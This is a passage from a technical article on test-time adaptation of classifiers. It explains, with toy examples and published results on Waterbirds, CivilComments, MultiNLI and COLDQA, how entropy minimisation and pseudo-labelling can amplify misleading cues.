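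Adapting on uncertain samples does worse, because the model misclassifies each one, and each error moves weight from the word to the cue. A random subset moves the weights in the same direction as the full batch on average, but with more noise. About one in six random subsets of 16 texts raises the weight on the word, while all of them raise the weight on the cue.

With the weights swapped, the classifier is right on every text, so accuracy cannot rise. Learning can still help with harder texts. Suppose a positive text has a fainter form of the stable word, with a value of 0.6 instead of 1, and a cue that points the wrong way. Its score is 0.6 × 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the classifier labels it negative. One step on the uncertain samples, with a learning rate of 1, raises the score to +0.09, which corrects the label. A step on all samples also corrects it, but only barely, with a score of +0.01.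 A step on the confident samples alone lowers the score to −0.17, which makes the error worse even though every pseudo-label in that step was correct.

The filter also misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If the word's weight stays at 1.0 and the cue's rises to 4.0, texts where the two conflict get a score of magnitude 3. The classifier is then wrong about these texts with 95% confidence, so they pass the 0.8 filter along with all the others. In this model, the errors pass once the cue's weight exceeds the word's by about 1.39. Starting from a gap of 0.5, four unfiltered steps at a learning rate of 1 are enough to reach that point, so a filter that would have excluded the errors at the start no longer does after those steps.

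Behind all of this is a simple rule for the gap $d = w_s - w_c$. For a full batch,

$$\Delta d = 2\eta(1-q)\,d\,p_d(1-p_d), \qquad p_d = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The gap always moves away from zero, in a direction that depends only on which feature starts ahead. The speed depends on how often the cue misleads. With small steps, no text in the original example ever changes its predicted label.

Changing the loss doesn't help in this example. Pseudo-labelling changes the original weights by −0.24 on the word and +0.29 on the cue. The gradients of both entropy and pseudo-label losses vanish near certainty, so *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) proposes a likelihood-ratio loss whose gradient stays constant. That loss changes the weights by −0.40 and +1.00, which amplifies the wrong cue faster.

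*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) gives a formal test of whether learning from one sample does harm in a linear model. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted label, $x$ the sample's features, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ the average features of the two true classes. An entropy step on the sample brings the classes' average scores closer together if

$$\hat{y}\,x \cdot (m_+ - m_-) < 0.$$

In the original example, the left side is −2.8 for a conflicting text and +1.2 for an agreeing one. The test correctly identifies the harmful texts, but it requires the true class averages, and it classifies the agreeing texts as helpful even though they correct no errors.

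### The same texts with the opposite answer

If the features exchange roles while the weights stay at 1.0 and 1.5, $c$ always matches the label and $s$ matches it in 30% of texts. The features still agree in 30% of the unlabelled texts and conflict in 70%, so the classifier gives the same probabilities and every selection rule produces the same update as before. The two cases therefore cannot be distinguished by any entropy threshold. But accuracy is now 100% instead of 30%, and learning from uncertain samples moves weight onto the reliable feature.

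Jhawar and Wang (2026) state the general version in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*. If two equally likely situations produce the same unlabelled evidence but have different best actions, any rule for choosing an action from that evidence is wrong at least half the time on average. In their small example, leaving the model unchanged gives an error of 56% in one situation and 21% in the other, while adapting it gives 25% and 53%. A few labels, or outside knowledge about the texts, could show which situation holds.

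Theories that promise successful adaptation usually exclude the bad case by assumption. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, measure how many steps a model needs to recover after a shift. They assume that near the source weights the gradient of the unlabelled loss $\psi$ roughly agrees with that of the true loss $\ell$:

$$\langle \nabla\psi, \nabla\ell \rangle \ge \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta,$$

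with $\alpha$ positive and $\zeta$ an allowance for imperfection. With the original weights of the two-cue example, the two gradients point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.81. With the weights swapped, the cosine is +0.89. The allowance could be large enough to cover the first case, but then the assumption would no longer ensure a useful update.

Zhou and colleagues also measure recovery against the model that minimises the unlabelled loss near the starting point, since perfect adaptation may not be achievable. In the original example, every classifier in a small neighbourhood of the starting weights has 30% accuracy, so a method could recover perfectly by this measure and still misclassify 70% of texts.

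There is also a cost to adapting when the shift is small. Jhawar and Wang analyse a classifier with one feature, whose values cluster around $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The source model separates the classes at zero. If both classes move by the same amount, adaptation moves the threshold to the average of the $n$ texts in the batch. That average is noisy, so moving the threshold pays off only when the shift exceeds roughly

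$$\delta_c \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

With $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and 32 texts, the break-even shift is about 0.4, a tenth of the distance between the classes. It halves when the batch is four times as large. If neighbouring texts resemble one another, as tweets on one topic do, the batch contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated texts would. Zhou and colleagues express this as a smaller effective batch size for the gradient.

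When class proportions change, the same correction can move the threshold in the wrong direction. If positive texts become more common but look the same as before, the feature's average rises, and the adapted threshold rises with it. But the best threshold falls, because an ambiguous text is now more likely to be positive. Jhawar and Wang prove that in this case moving the threshold to the average is always worse than leaving it alone, even with unlimited data. This is only one simple form of adaptation, but confusing a shifted distribution with a changed class mix seems particularly likely in sentiment data, where the mix varies so much.

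### When entropy minimisation removes the cue

Under stricter conditions, learning from unlabelled data can remove a misleading feature completely. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove this for a linear model in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. The model's input consists of a signal that determines the label and a spurious feature. The spurious feature is correlated with the label in the source data, but in the target data it is Gaussian noise, independent of both the signal and the label. In the two-cue example, this independence would mean $q = 0.5$.

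The analysis replaces the entropy with $e^{-|z|}$, which behaves similarly at high confidence and is easier to work with mathematically. It also rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step, so the model can't lower the loss just by inflating its scores and has to change the relative sizes of the weights.

Descent can reduce the weight on the cue when the signal is strong. Suppose the signal contributes 2 to a text's score and the cue adds or subtracts 1, equally often. The average loss is $(e^{-3}+e^{-1})/2 = 0.209$, compared with $e^{-2} = 0.135$ without the cue. The cue lowers the loss when it agrees with the signal but raises it by more when it disagrees, so descent reduces its weight. If the signal contributes nothing, the loss is $e^{-1} = 0.368$ with the cue and 1 without it, so descent increases the weight. Whether the weight grows or shrinks overall depends on the balance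 between texts with a strong signal and texts with a weak one.

The theorem makes that balance favourable through two assumptions:

1. In the target data the signal forms well-separated clusters. Each has a single peak and is neither too broad nor too narrow.
2. The source classifier already puts substantial weight on the signal, the cue contributes only a little variation to its scores, and its average loss on the target data is small.

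If the step size is small enough, the weight on the spurious feature then falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ after a number of steps that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With finite data, the number of unlabelled examples that suffices grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the remaining weight takes up to 16 times as many examples. In a simpler case, where the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class, Chen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate source classifier converges to the best possible classifier.

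Adaptation can fail when either assumption is violated. If the classifier ignores the signal, it can become more confident only by relying more on the cue. Adaptation can also fail when average entropy is low, if most examples are classified correctly with near certainty but a small, isolated group is uncertain. As the derivation above shows, the confident examples contribute little to the update, so the small group dominates it and increases the classifier's reliance on the cue. Chen and colleagues require smooth clusters to prevent this, because examples at intermediate confidence can still reduce that reliance.

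The bad outcome in the original two-cue example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example breaks the theorem's conditions. The cue has the larger weight and is not independent of the label, and the stable word takes only two values.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 95% of source images and was random in the target. Entropy minimisation raised a small neural network's accuracy on target images from 82% to 91%. When the colour matched in 97% of source images, accuracy instead fell from 72% to 67%. In a version with two classes, self-training corrected the network's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the cue for gender, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but the network also kept training on labelled source photographs,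 which test-time adaptation does not allow.

There is probably no single level of accuracy above which a model benefits from learning from its own predictions. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to infographics, on which all of them did badly. Adaptation raised a large network's error from 77.9% to 94.3% but lowered a much smaller network's error from 89.6% to 85.1%, even though the large network was more accurate to begin with.

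Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, develop a theory of how a strong student learns from the predictions of a fixed, weaker teacher. Their data contain a majority group and a minority group, such as animals in typical and untypical surroundings. If the minority is equally common in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data, the student always improves on the teacher given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited data. Retraining on the student's high-confidence samples helped in their image experiments, including the Waterbirds benchmark. However, their student starts with better features than its teacher, while in test-time adaptation the two usually start as the same model, which removes one reason to expect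 an improvement.

### Gains first, damage later

Image networks can improve by learning from wrong predictions, contrary to what the two-cue example suggests. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took noisy photographs from ImageNet-C, removed the roughly 45% that the network classified correctly, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

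They attribute this to changes in the embeddings, the feature vectors the network computes before it chooses a class. Entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters, so an update can bring images of the same class together even when the model has labelled them wrongly. Accuracy rises while the clusters stay close to the average embeddings of the training classes, then falls as they drift away.

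To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a standard image network for 50,000 steps on many kinds of corrupted images. They measured how compact and well separated the clusters were (the Silhouette score) and how far the cluster centres lay from the matching averages of the training classes. Clustering became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. While accuracy was rising, larger gains in clustering went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Once it began to fall, accuracy dropped more when the cluster centres were farther from the training classes (−0.79). These correlations fit the explanation but don't prove that drifting away from the training classes causes the loss of accuracy, since something else that changes during long adaptation may cause both.

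In the experiment by Press and colleagues, errors caused by noise probably vary from image to image, so many of the bad updates may cancel while useful structure remains. In the two-cue example, every error has the same cause and adds to the same weight. Rusak and colleagues adapted a standard network on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because that network gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy rose from zero to 0.13%, about the level of guessing. The two results don't conflict, because Rusak and colleagues tested the network on the same hard photographs, whereas Press and colleagues used separate images that included easy ones. A training set full of errors may be harmless or useless depending on what caused the errors.

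Press and colleagues found that the step at which gains turn into losses depends on the data. Rusak and colleagues saw both entropy minimisation and a noise-tolerant form of pseudo-labelling collapse after enough passes through the images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tracked Tent over 256 batches of damaged images without resetting the model. Tent's accuracy did not improve steadily, while EATA and a method that only recomputed the normalisation statistics did.

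Measuring the distance to the training classes requires training data, so Press and colleagues propose running the adaptation and counting how many predictions change, with more weight on those that were originally confident. Across 23 image datasets, this method estimated accuracy with an average error of 5.75 percentage points. It would fail badly in the two-cue example, where no prediction changes and 70% are wrong. Few changed predictions may mean that the classifier is accurate, or that it consistently relies on the wrong cue.

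### From a biased classifier to a collapsed one

Late failure often takes the form of collapse, in which the model assigns nearly every input to one class. Kang and Guo prove that if every sample in a batch has the same top class and the entropy loss averages $L$ nats, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$. This lower bound is about 61% at 0.5 nats and 90% at 0.1 nats, and it approaches 100% as the loss approaches zero. In their experiments, image corruption makes the embeddings more alike, which creates a bias shared across samples. A run of tweets that all contain the same name might have a similar effect on a text classifier, though Kang and Guo did not test that.

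The variety term in SHOT turns out to be weakest where the danger is greatest. Give it a weight $\beta$, so that the loss is the average entropy minus $\beta$ times the entropy of the average prediction. If all predictions are the same vector $p$, the loss becomes

$$H(p) - \beta H(p) = (1-\beta)\,H(p).$$

With SHOT's weight of 1, this is zero for any $p$, so the loss neither encourages nor resists collapse. Kang and Guo therefore add a term that pulls the average prediction towards an estimate of the class proportions, which they make before adaptation from the model's ranking of the classes. For text, how well this term protects against collapse depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and a source classifier that relies on a local cue may also rank the classes wrongly.

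How strongly the examples influence one another also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a solvable model of reinforcement learning in which a system rewards its own answers. In runs that collapse, the self-assessed reward climbs to 0.999 while accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Collapse becomes likely once the number of problems passes a critical number, which drops from 5,750 to 60 when the coupling between problems is made eight times as strong. This is a reason to worry about common words and stylistic habits, which link many texts at once, although the paper doesn't model a text classifier.

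Rusak and colleagues solved an even smaller model, with two data points, to find out when self-training makes a linear network's scores shrink to zero. This failure is different from assigning every text to one class. A temperature divides the scores before they become probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. With pseudo-labels, the scores don't shrink to zero if the student's temperature is higher than the teacher's. With entropy minimisation, they don't shrink to zero if the student's temperature is more than half the teacher's. The usual setting, with both temperatures at 1, meets the condition for entropy minimisation. Yet the same paper reports collapse in real networks after long entropy minimisation, so stability with two data points doesn't guarantee stability with thousands.

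### What changes in a deep text classifier

All the experiments above used images or artificial data, and the proofs mostly concern fixed features. In a linear model, an update on text $x$ changes the score of another text $x'$ by

$$\Delta z(x') = \eta\,z\,p(1-p)\;x \cdot x'.$$

The last factor measures how much the two texts share features. It is zero between an agreeing positive text, (1, 1), and a conflicting one, (1, −1), which is why the confident samples left the errors in place. In a deep network, for a small step, the dot product of the two texts' score gradients replaces $x \cdot x'$, and it is unlikely to be exactly zero. Confident tweets could therefore correct uncertain ones or make them worse, and the two-cue example doesn't show which.

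The features of a deep model also change as it learns. A linear model gives "great" the same weight in every context, but BERT represents the word differently in "great, another delay" and "great service", and an update may make the two representations more or less similar. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover these changes.

The theorem's smoothness condition is also doubtful for text. A name or hashtag is either in a tweet or not, and the tweets that contain it may form the kind of isolated group that makes the proof fail. But a pretrained language model may spread these tweets out according to the rest of their wording, which could supply the intermediate cases the theorem requires. An experimenter who knows the cue and has labels for the conflicting texts can test this by measuring whether updates on confident texts raise or lower the scores of the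 right answers.

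## Experiments in which the misleading cue is known

In some datasets, every example is labeled with both its class and whether a known misleading cue is present. Researchers can then group the test examples by each combination of class and cue and measure accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy. It usually comes from a group in which the cue suggests the wrong class, so it tends to fall when adaptation makes a model rely more on the cue, even if average accuracy barely changes.

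### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is an image dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, while in the test images bird and background are uncorrelated.

In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee and colleagues adapted an image network trained on Waterbirds. They ran the same comparison on coloured handwritten digits, which a smaller network classified as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Colour matched the class in 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The table gives accuracy in percent. DeYO is their method, and SENTRY is an older method that selects images by whether predictions stay the same when the image is altered.

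| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Digits, average | Digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.16 | 64.90 | 63.40 | 20.05 |
| Tent | 82.95 | 54.14 | 57.06 | 9.80 |
| EATA | 82.38 | 52.38 | 60.81 | 17.98 |
| SAR | 82.60 | 53.41 | 58.37 | 12.36 |
| SENTRY | 85.77 | 60.90 | 63.23 | 15.78 |
| DeYO | 87.42 | 73.92 | 78.24 | 67.39 |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points but worst-group accuracy by 10.8. Other groups must have improved enough to offset most of this loss in the average. With SENTRY, the average was more misleading, rising by 2.6 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 4.0. EATA and SAR, which use confidence filters, both had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than Tent on Waterbirds.

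To find out why, Lee and colleagues sorted the images in the worst group by entropy. The quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. They also ranked the group's images from most to least confident and plotted the error rate among the top-ranked images as they included more of them. The area under this curve is the average error rate over all cut-offs, and it was 56.3% when entropy was the measure of confidence. A random ranking would give about the group's overall error rate, which is 35% for the unadapted network. If they used that network for the ranking, picking confident predictions in this group was considerably worse than picking at random.

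This makes sense for a group in which the background always contradicts the bird. A very confident prediction there often means that the background was conspicuous and the bird was not. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction fit this explanation. Among very confident predictions, correct ones were based mainly on the bird, while wrong ones were based more on the background. Where the background matches the bird, high confidence probably goes with correct answers, so entropy can look reliable over the whole test set.

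The Waterbirds background is independent of the label in the target data, as the theorem of Chen and colleagues requires. Tent still lowered accuracy on the worst group, so at least one of the theorem's other conditions must have failed. The source network may have relied too heavily on backgrounds.

### Destroying the shape of the bird

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into a 4 by 4 grid, shuffles the patches and runs the network again. This breaks up the bird but keeps the colours and textures within each patch, including those of the background. DeYO then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat{y}$ falls between the image $x$ and its shuffled version $x'$:

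$$\text{fall} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x').$$

Suppose the network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for the original image and 0.90 for the shuffled one. The probability falls by 0.05, so the prediction hardly depends on the bird's shape. If the probability for the shuffled image were 0.35 instead, the fall would be 0.60.

On Waterbirds, DeYO learns from an image only if shuffling it lowers the predicted class's probability by more than 0.5, which in a two-class task means that the prediction reverses. The entropy must also be below 0.347 nats, equivalent to a confidence of about 89%. DeYO gives more weight to images with low entropy and a large fall in probability, but its loss is still entropy and it updates only the normalisation weights. When used to rank predictions in the worst group, the fall in probability scored 14.75%, compared with 56.3% for entropy.

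The confidence filter lowered accuracy. In a separate set of runs without weighting, Tent reached 55.3%, the confidence filter alone 54.9%, the shape test alone 66.6%, and both together 62.6%. With weighting, the shape test reached 76.0% alone and 73.1% with the confidence filter. The paper labels these figures as averages, but they match its worst-group results. One possible reason for the drop is that the confidence filter discards images in which bird and background conflict. As in the two-cue example, these are the images that can shift weight from one feature to the other.

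DeYO's advantage over the other methods may be partly due to its learning rate, which Lee and colleagues set to five times the usual value on Waterbirds because DeYO rejects so many images. The higher rate doesn't explain why DeYO improved worst-group accuracy while the other methods lowered it, but it may have made the improvement larger. None of the 16 variants they compared selects images at random, so it remains uncertain exactly how much the shape test contributed.

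A better source model can also matter more than the adaptation method. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. The classifier reached 85.8% in the worst group without adaptation, 12 points more than DeYO.

### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

DeYO's results can depend heavily on the random seed. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on photographs with severe zoom blur, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the seed.

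| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

A developer who chose the run with the lowest entropy would get 34.6% accuracy, while another run reached 45.1%. Choosing the run with the highest entropy would give even lower accuracy. Across all five runs, the correlation between entropy and accuracy is about 0.1, although five runs are too few to estimate it well.

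Shamsi and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different settings of the weights reach the same low entropy and the loss does not favour the accurate ones. The settings need not differ much. Each run moved the normalisation weights about 0.92 from the source model, and two runs ended about 0.51 apart on average. The angle between two typical updates was therefore only about 32 degrees, yet accuracy varied by up to 12 points.

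Earlier results for the same blur were similarly unstable. When Lee and colleagues used DeYO to adapt a standard network to single images, the network averaged 24.4% ± 9.8 points, compared with 24.9% without adaptation.

Entropy is therefore a poor measure for monitoring adaptation. The loss pushes it down in good and bad runs alike, so a fall in entropy shows little more than that the optimiser works. Entropy can still help detect collapse if it drops almost to zero while nearly all predictions go to one class. To choose between runs, or to decide whether to keep adapting, a developer needs some labels. With 200 labelled images, a gap like the one between 45.1% and 34.6% would be about twice its standard error. If the developer suspects a particular cue, the labelled sample should include enough examples in which it misleads, because a small random sample may contain very few.

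The zoom blur experiment involves no known misleading cue, so it doesn't show that the less accurate runs relied on one. Shamsi and colleagues propose adapting several copies of the normalisation weights, pushing the copies apart during adaptation and averaging their predictions. They report gains of 2 to 3 points when adapting to single images. A developer could also treat disagreement between the copies as a sign that adaptation is unstable, but copies that all rely on the same cue would agree.

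### Removing the cue from the features

DeYO avoids learning from predictions that seem to rely on a cue. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, try to remove the cue itself. Their method, TACT, needs a way to alter an input that changes the cue but not the correct class. It then processes each input in four steps:

1. TACT makes many altered copies of the input, often 128 or more, and computes a feature vector for each.
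2. It finds the directions in which these vectors vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. If the copies differ only in the cue, these directions should represent the cue.
3. It subtracts the part of the original feature vector $z$ that lies along the top $m$ directions, $e_1$ to $e_m$:

$$\hat{z} = z - \sum_{i=1}^{m}(z \cdot e_i)\,e_i.$$

4. It trims the classifier's class vectors in the same way, averages them over all batches so far, and chooses the class whose averaged vector best matches $\hat{z}$.

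Suppose a harmless comment mentions a religion. The directions that TACT removes add 1.5 to the log-odds of "toxic", and the other features subtract 1.0. The total is +0.5, so the classifier labels the comment toxic. After trimming, the total is −1.0, and the classifier correctly labels the comment non-toxic. But if the removed directions also contain real evidence of toxicity, trimming can make a correct label wrong.

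TACT doesn't train on its own predictions, so a mistake can't reinforce itself as it can under entropy minimisation. Liu and colleagues tested it on five datasets, one of which was text.

| Dataset | Data type | Measure | No adaptation | TACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | Audio | F1 score, averaged over species | 22.74 | 31.14 |
| Camelyon17 | Images of tissue | Accuracy | 62.31 | 70.17 |
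| CivilComments | Text | Worst-group accuracy | 55.38 | 71.80 |
| ImageNet-R | Images, such as drawings of objects | Accuracy | 41.83 | 43.59 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs | Accuracy | 62.97 | 63.33 |

The gains are largest where the researchers knew what had changed between source and target. They didn't know this for the two ImageNet sets, so they used general-purpose alterations. A poor choice of alteration can lower accuracy. Changing only the colours of the ImageNet-V2 photographs reduced it to 61.88%, perhaps because colour helps to identify many objects.

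TACT also assumes that the cue and the real evidence lie in perpendicular directions. With general-purpose alterations on the tissue images, removing the direction of greatest variation reduced accuracy, so Liu and colleagues kept it and started removing from the next one. They suspect that the first direction contained information about the tumours. They recommend choosing an alteration by testing on a small set of labelled target examples. They also used target labels to choose the settings of every method in their comparison, so a developer without labels may not get results as good.

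### Identity terms in online comments

CivilComments contains online comments that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), toxic comments mention certain identities more often than other comments do. A classifier may therefore treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a common test for this. It uses 16 overlapping groups, with one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments for each of eight identities mentioned, such as female, Muslim or Black.

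To vary the cue, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 80 neutral sentences, such as "This is a post about Black and White communities," and added randomly chosen ones before or after each comment. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.4 points with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.

With BERT, it rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.8%. Liu and colleagues also achieved much of the DistilBERT gain without adaptation, by adding the sentences to the training data instead. That classifier reached 64.6%, and applying TACT to it raised the figure to 68.8%. They give no average accuracy for CivilComments, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell for other groups.

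The added sentences may not always be neutral either. "They don't belong here" could refer to spam posts, but it becomes much more hostile after a sentence about Black and White people. Adding that sentence then changes the correct label as well as the cue.

The same experiment tested Tent and SAR, which learn from their own predictions. Both left DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy unchanged at 55.38%. This is weak evidence that they are harmless on text, because Liu and colleagues used the target labels to choose among learning rates as low as 0.000001. If higher rates reduced accuracy, that procedure would favour a rate so low that the weights barely change.

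SHOT reduced worst-group accuracy to 13.9%, probably because it pushes predictions toward an even split between classes, while toxic comments are a small minority. Liu and colleagues did not run DeYO on the comments and do not say why.

### Negation and word overlap

In MultiNLI, a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation word in the second sentence, a pattern that *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) traces to how the data was collected. Researchers usually check for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and divide each of the three classes into pairs with and without a negation word, which gives six groups.

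The word "not" is also a misleading cue in fact-checking, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) gives the example "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage." The evidence supports this claim, but a classifier that has learned to associate "not" with refutation may reject it.

Word overlap is another known cue in MultiNLI. A classifier can learn to predict that one sentence implies another when the two share most of their words. *AGRO* (2022) groups examples by the amount of overlap. HANS is a separate test set built to reveal this reliance on overlap. It contains pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which use the same words but differ in meaning.

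A search turned up no worst-group results for test-time adaptation on MultiNLI or HANS. The closest is a method that Sun and colleagues tested on MultiNLI and CivilComments. It leaves the weights alone and corrects the predictions for changes in how common each group is. The classifier first learns to predict the class $y$ and the cue $z$ together, which requires cue labels in the training data. With $p_s$ for source probabilities and $p_t$ for target probabilities, the correction is

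$$p_t(y,z|x) \propto p_s(y,z|x)\,\frac{p_t(y,z)}{p_s(y,z)}.$$

Suppose a comment mentions an identity, and the classifier gives it a 0.55 probability of being toxic and 0.45 of being harmless. In the source data, 10% of all comments are toxic and mention an identity, and 30% are harmless and mention one. In the target data, the shares are 5% and 35%. The correction multiplies 0.55 by 5/10 and 0.45 by 35/30, which gives 0.275 and 0.525. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability of "toxic" is 0.34, so the label changes to harmless. The method estimates the target shares from unlabelled text by repeatedly correcting the predictions and averaging them. The method is sound only if the distribution of texts within each group is the same in the source and target data and the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

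The cue remains useful under this method, as long as the classifier knows how the cue now relates to the class. On text, however, the correction brought no gain in average accuracy. It scored 82.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 82.7% for an ordinary classifier, and 85.0% on CivilComments, compared with 88.0%. Sun and colleagues also report worst-group accuracies of 76.3% and 79.3%, well above the ordinary classifier's 68.6% and 68.2%, but they measured these before any correction for the target data. The improvement therefore came from training with cue labels. (Their CivilComments figures use four broad groups, so they aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.)

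The standard MultiNLI split is also a poor test of adaptation, because its training and test sets have the same mix of groups. Negation remains a useful clue for most test sentences, so a method that relies on it more heavily may raise average accuracy. In Waterbirds, the background does not predict the label at test time. A comparable text experiment would resample the test set so that negation words are equally common in all three classes, then report accuracy for all six groups before and after adaptation.

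### Why shuffling words is different from shuffling patches

DeYO's shape test works on Waterbirds because shuffling an image destroys the bird's shape, which is the real evidence, but preserves the background's colours and textures, which are the misleading cue. In text, the effects of shuffling and of removing the cue both depend on what the cue is.

| Known cue | Effect of shuffling the words | Effect of removing the cue |
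|---|---|---|
| Identity term | Leaves both the term and any insulting words in place | Usually keeps the label, unless the term is what makes the comment toxic |
| Negation word | Keeps the word but may attach it to a different part of the sentence | Often reverses the correct answer |
| Word overlap | Keeps the overlap but destroys who did what to whom | Requires a rewrite with different words |

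Shuffling is therefore a poor test for identity terms. A comment full of insults would probably still be labeled "toxic" after shuffling, and DeYO's rule would reject it because the prediction hardly changed, even though the label is correct. The same would happen to "terrible service, awful food" in sentiment classification, where individual words provide much of the real evidence.

Shuffling the words of a sentence that contains a negation can change its meaning. For example, "not good, just cheap" can become "not just cheap, good", so a change in the prediction may only show that the classifier has classified the new sentence correctly.

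Word overlap is the closest match to Waterbirds. If a classifier predicts that one sentence implies another, and the prediction stays the same when the words of the second are shuffled, the classifier may be relying on overlap. However, shuffled sentences are usually ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone.

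## Benchmarks with one fixed shift in the text

Few text benchmarks label misleading cues, so most measure whether adaptation raises accuracy on the target text, but not which cues the model relied on before and after. The simplest design uses one fixed shift at a time. The model starts with its source weights, adapts to one target set as the examples arrive, and returns to those weights before the next set. Most early results with this design come from question answering.

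### Question answering as classification

In extractive question answering, a model marks the answer to a question in a passage by choosing its start and end tokens. Each choice is a classification over the token positions, so entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling work the same way as they do for sentiment or toxicity classification.

The classes themselves are less like document labels. "Positive" means the same thing for every review, while position 57 holds a different word in every passage. The model scores each position by applying one weight vector $w$ to that token's features $h_i$:

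$$z_i = w \cdot h_i.$$

An update that makes the model more confident about position 57 strengthens its response to features of the word there, such as being a year when the question starts with "when", but hardly favours position 57 in the next passage. A model of this kind is therefore unlikely to collapse to an arbitrary position. The exception is position 0, a special token that the model chooses when the passage contains no answer. That choice means the same thing in every passage, so it behaves like a document label.

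Unlike a sentiment label, an answer can also be nearly right. Exact match counts only answers that agree fully with the reference, while F1 gives credit for shared words. If the reference is "1912" and the model marks "in 1912", the exact match score is 0 and the F1 score is two thirds.

### COLDQA

Ye and colleagues built the benchmark COLDQA to test adaptation under several kinds of shift. They trained the multilingual model XLM-R on SQuAD, a set of English questions about Wikipedia passages, and adapted it separately to each target set. Among the targets, NoiseQA has questions with errors from speech recognition, typing or machine translation, in a natural and a synthetic version. XQuAD and MLQA have questions in other languages, and five English datasets come from other domains. The table gives exact match in percent for the large version of XLM-R, with results for each adaptation method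 averaged over three random seeds. OIL is Ye and colleagues' own method, in which a student model learns from a slowly changing expert model.

| Target data | No adaptation | Tent | Pseudo-labels | OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseQA, synthetic | 65.55 | 52.91 | 71.26 | 71.57 |
| NoiseQA, natural | 64.17 | 54.29 | 69.32 | 70.11 |
| XQuAD, 11 languages | 63.15 | 63.22 | 64.05 | 64.19 |
| MLQA, 7 languages | 53.87 | 52.72 | 54.27 | 54.41 |
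| Other domains | 46.18 | 49.65 | 50.12 | 49.93 |
| Average | 58.58 | 54.56 | 61.80 | 62.04 |

Tent's average loss of four points comes mainly from the noisy questions, which make up two of the five rows. Across the other three rows, Tent gains 0.8 points. With the smaller base version of XLM-R, Tent raises the overall score slightly, from 55.11 to 56.24, while pseudo-labels reach 56.45 and OIL reaches 57.06.

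Exact match rose more than F1 in these experiments. With OIL, the large model gained 3.5 points in exact match and 2.4 in F1. With Tent, the base model gained 1.1 and 0.5, and on the other domains its F1 fell while exact match rose. Part of the improvement may therefore come from marking the start and end of an answer more precisely, which would not help a classifier that chooses among three document labels.

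The results for the other domains vary even more in the table that lists each dataset separately. This table also adds a second source model, trained with xTune, which regularises source training to make the model more robust.

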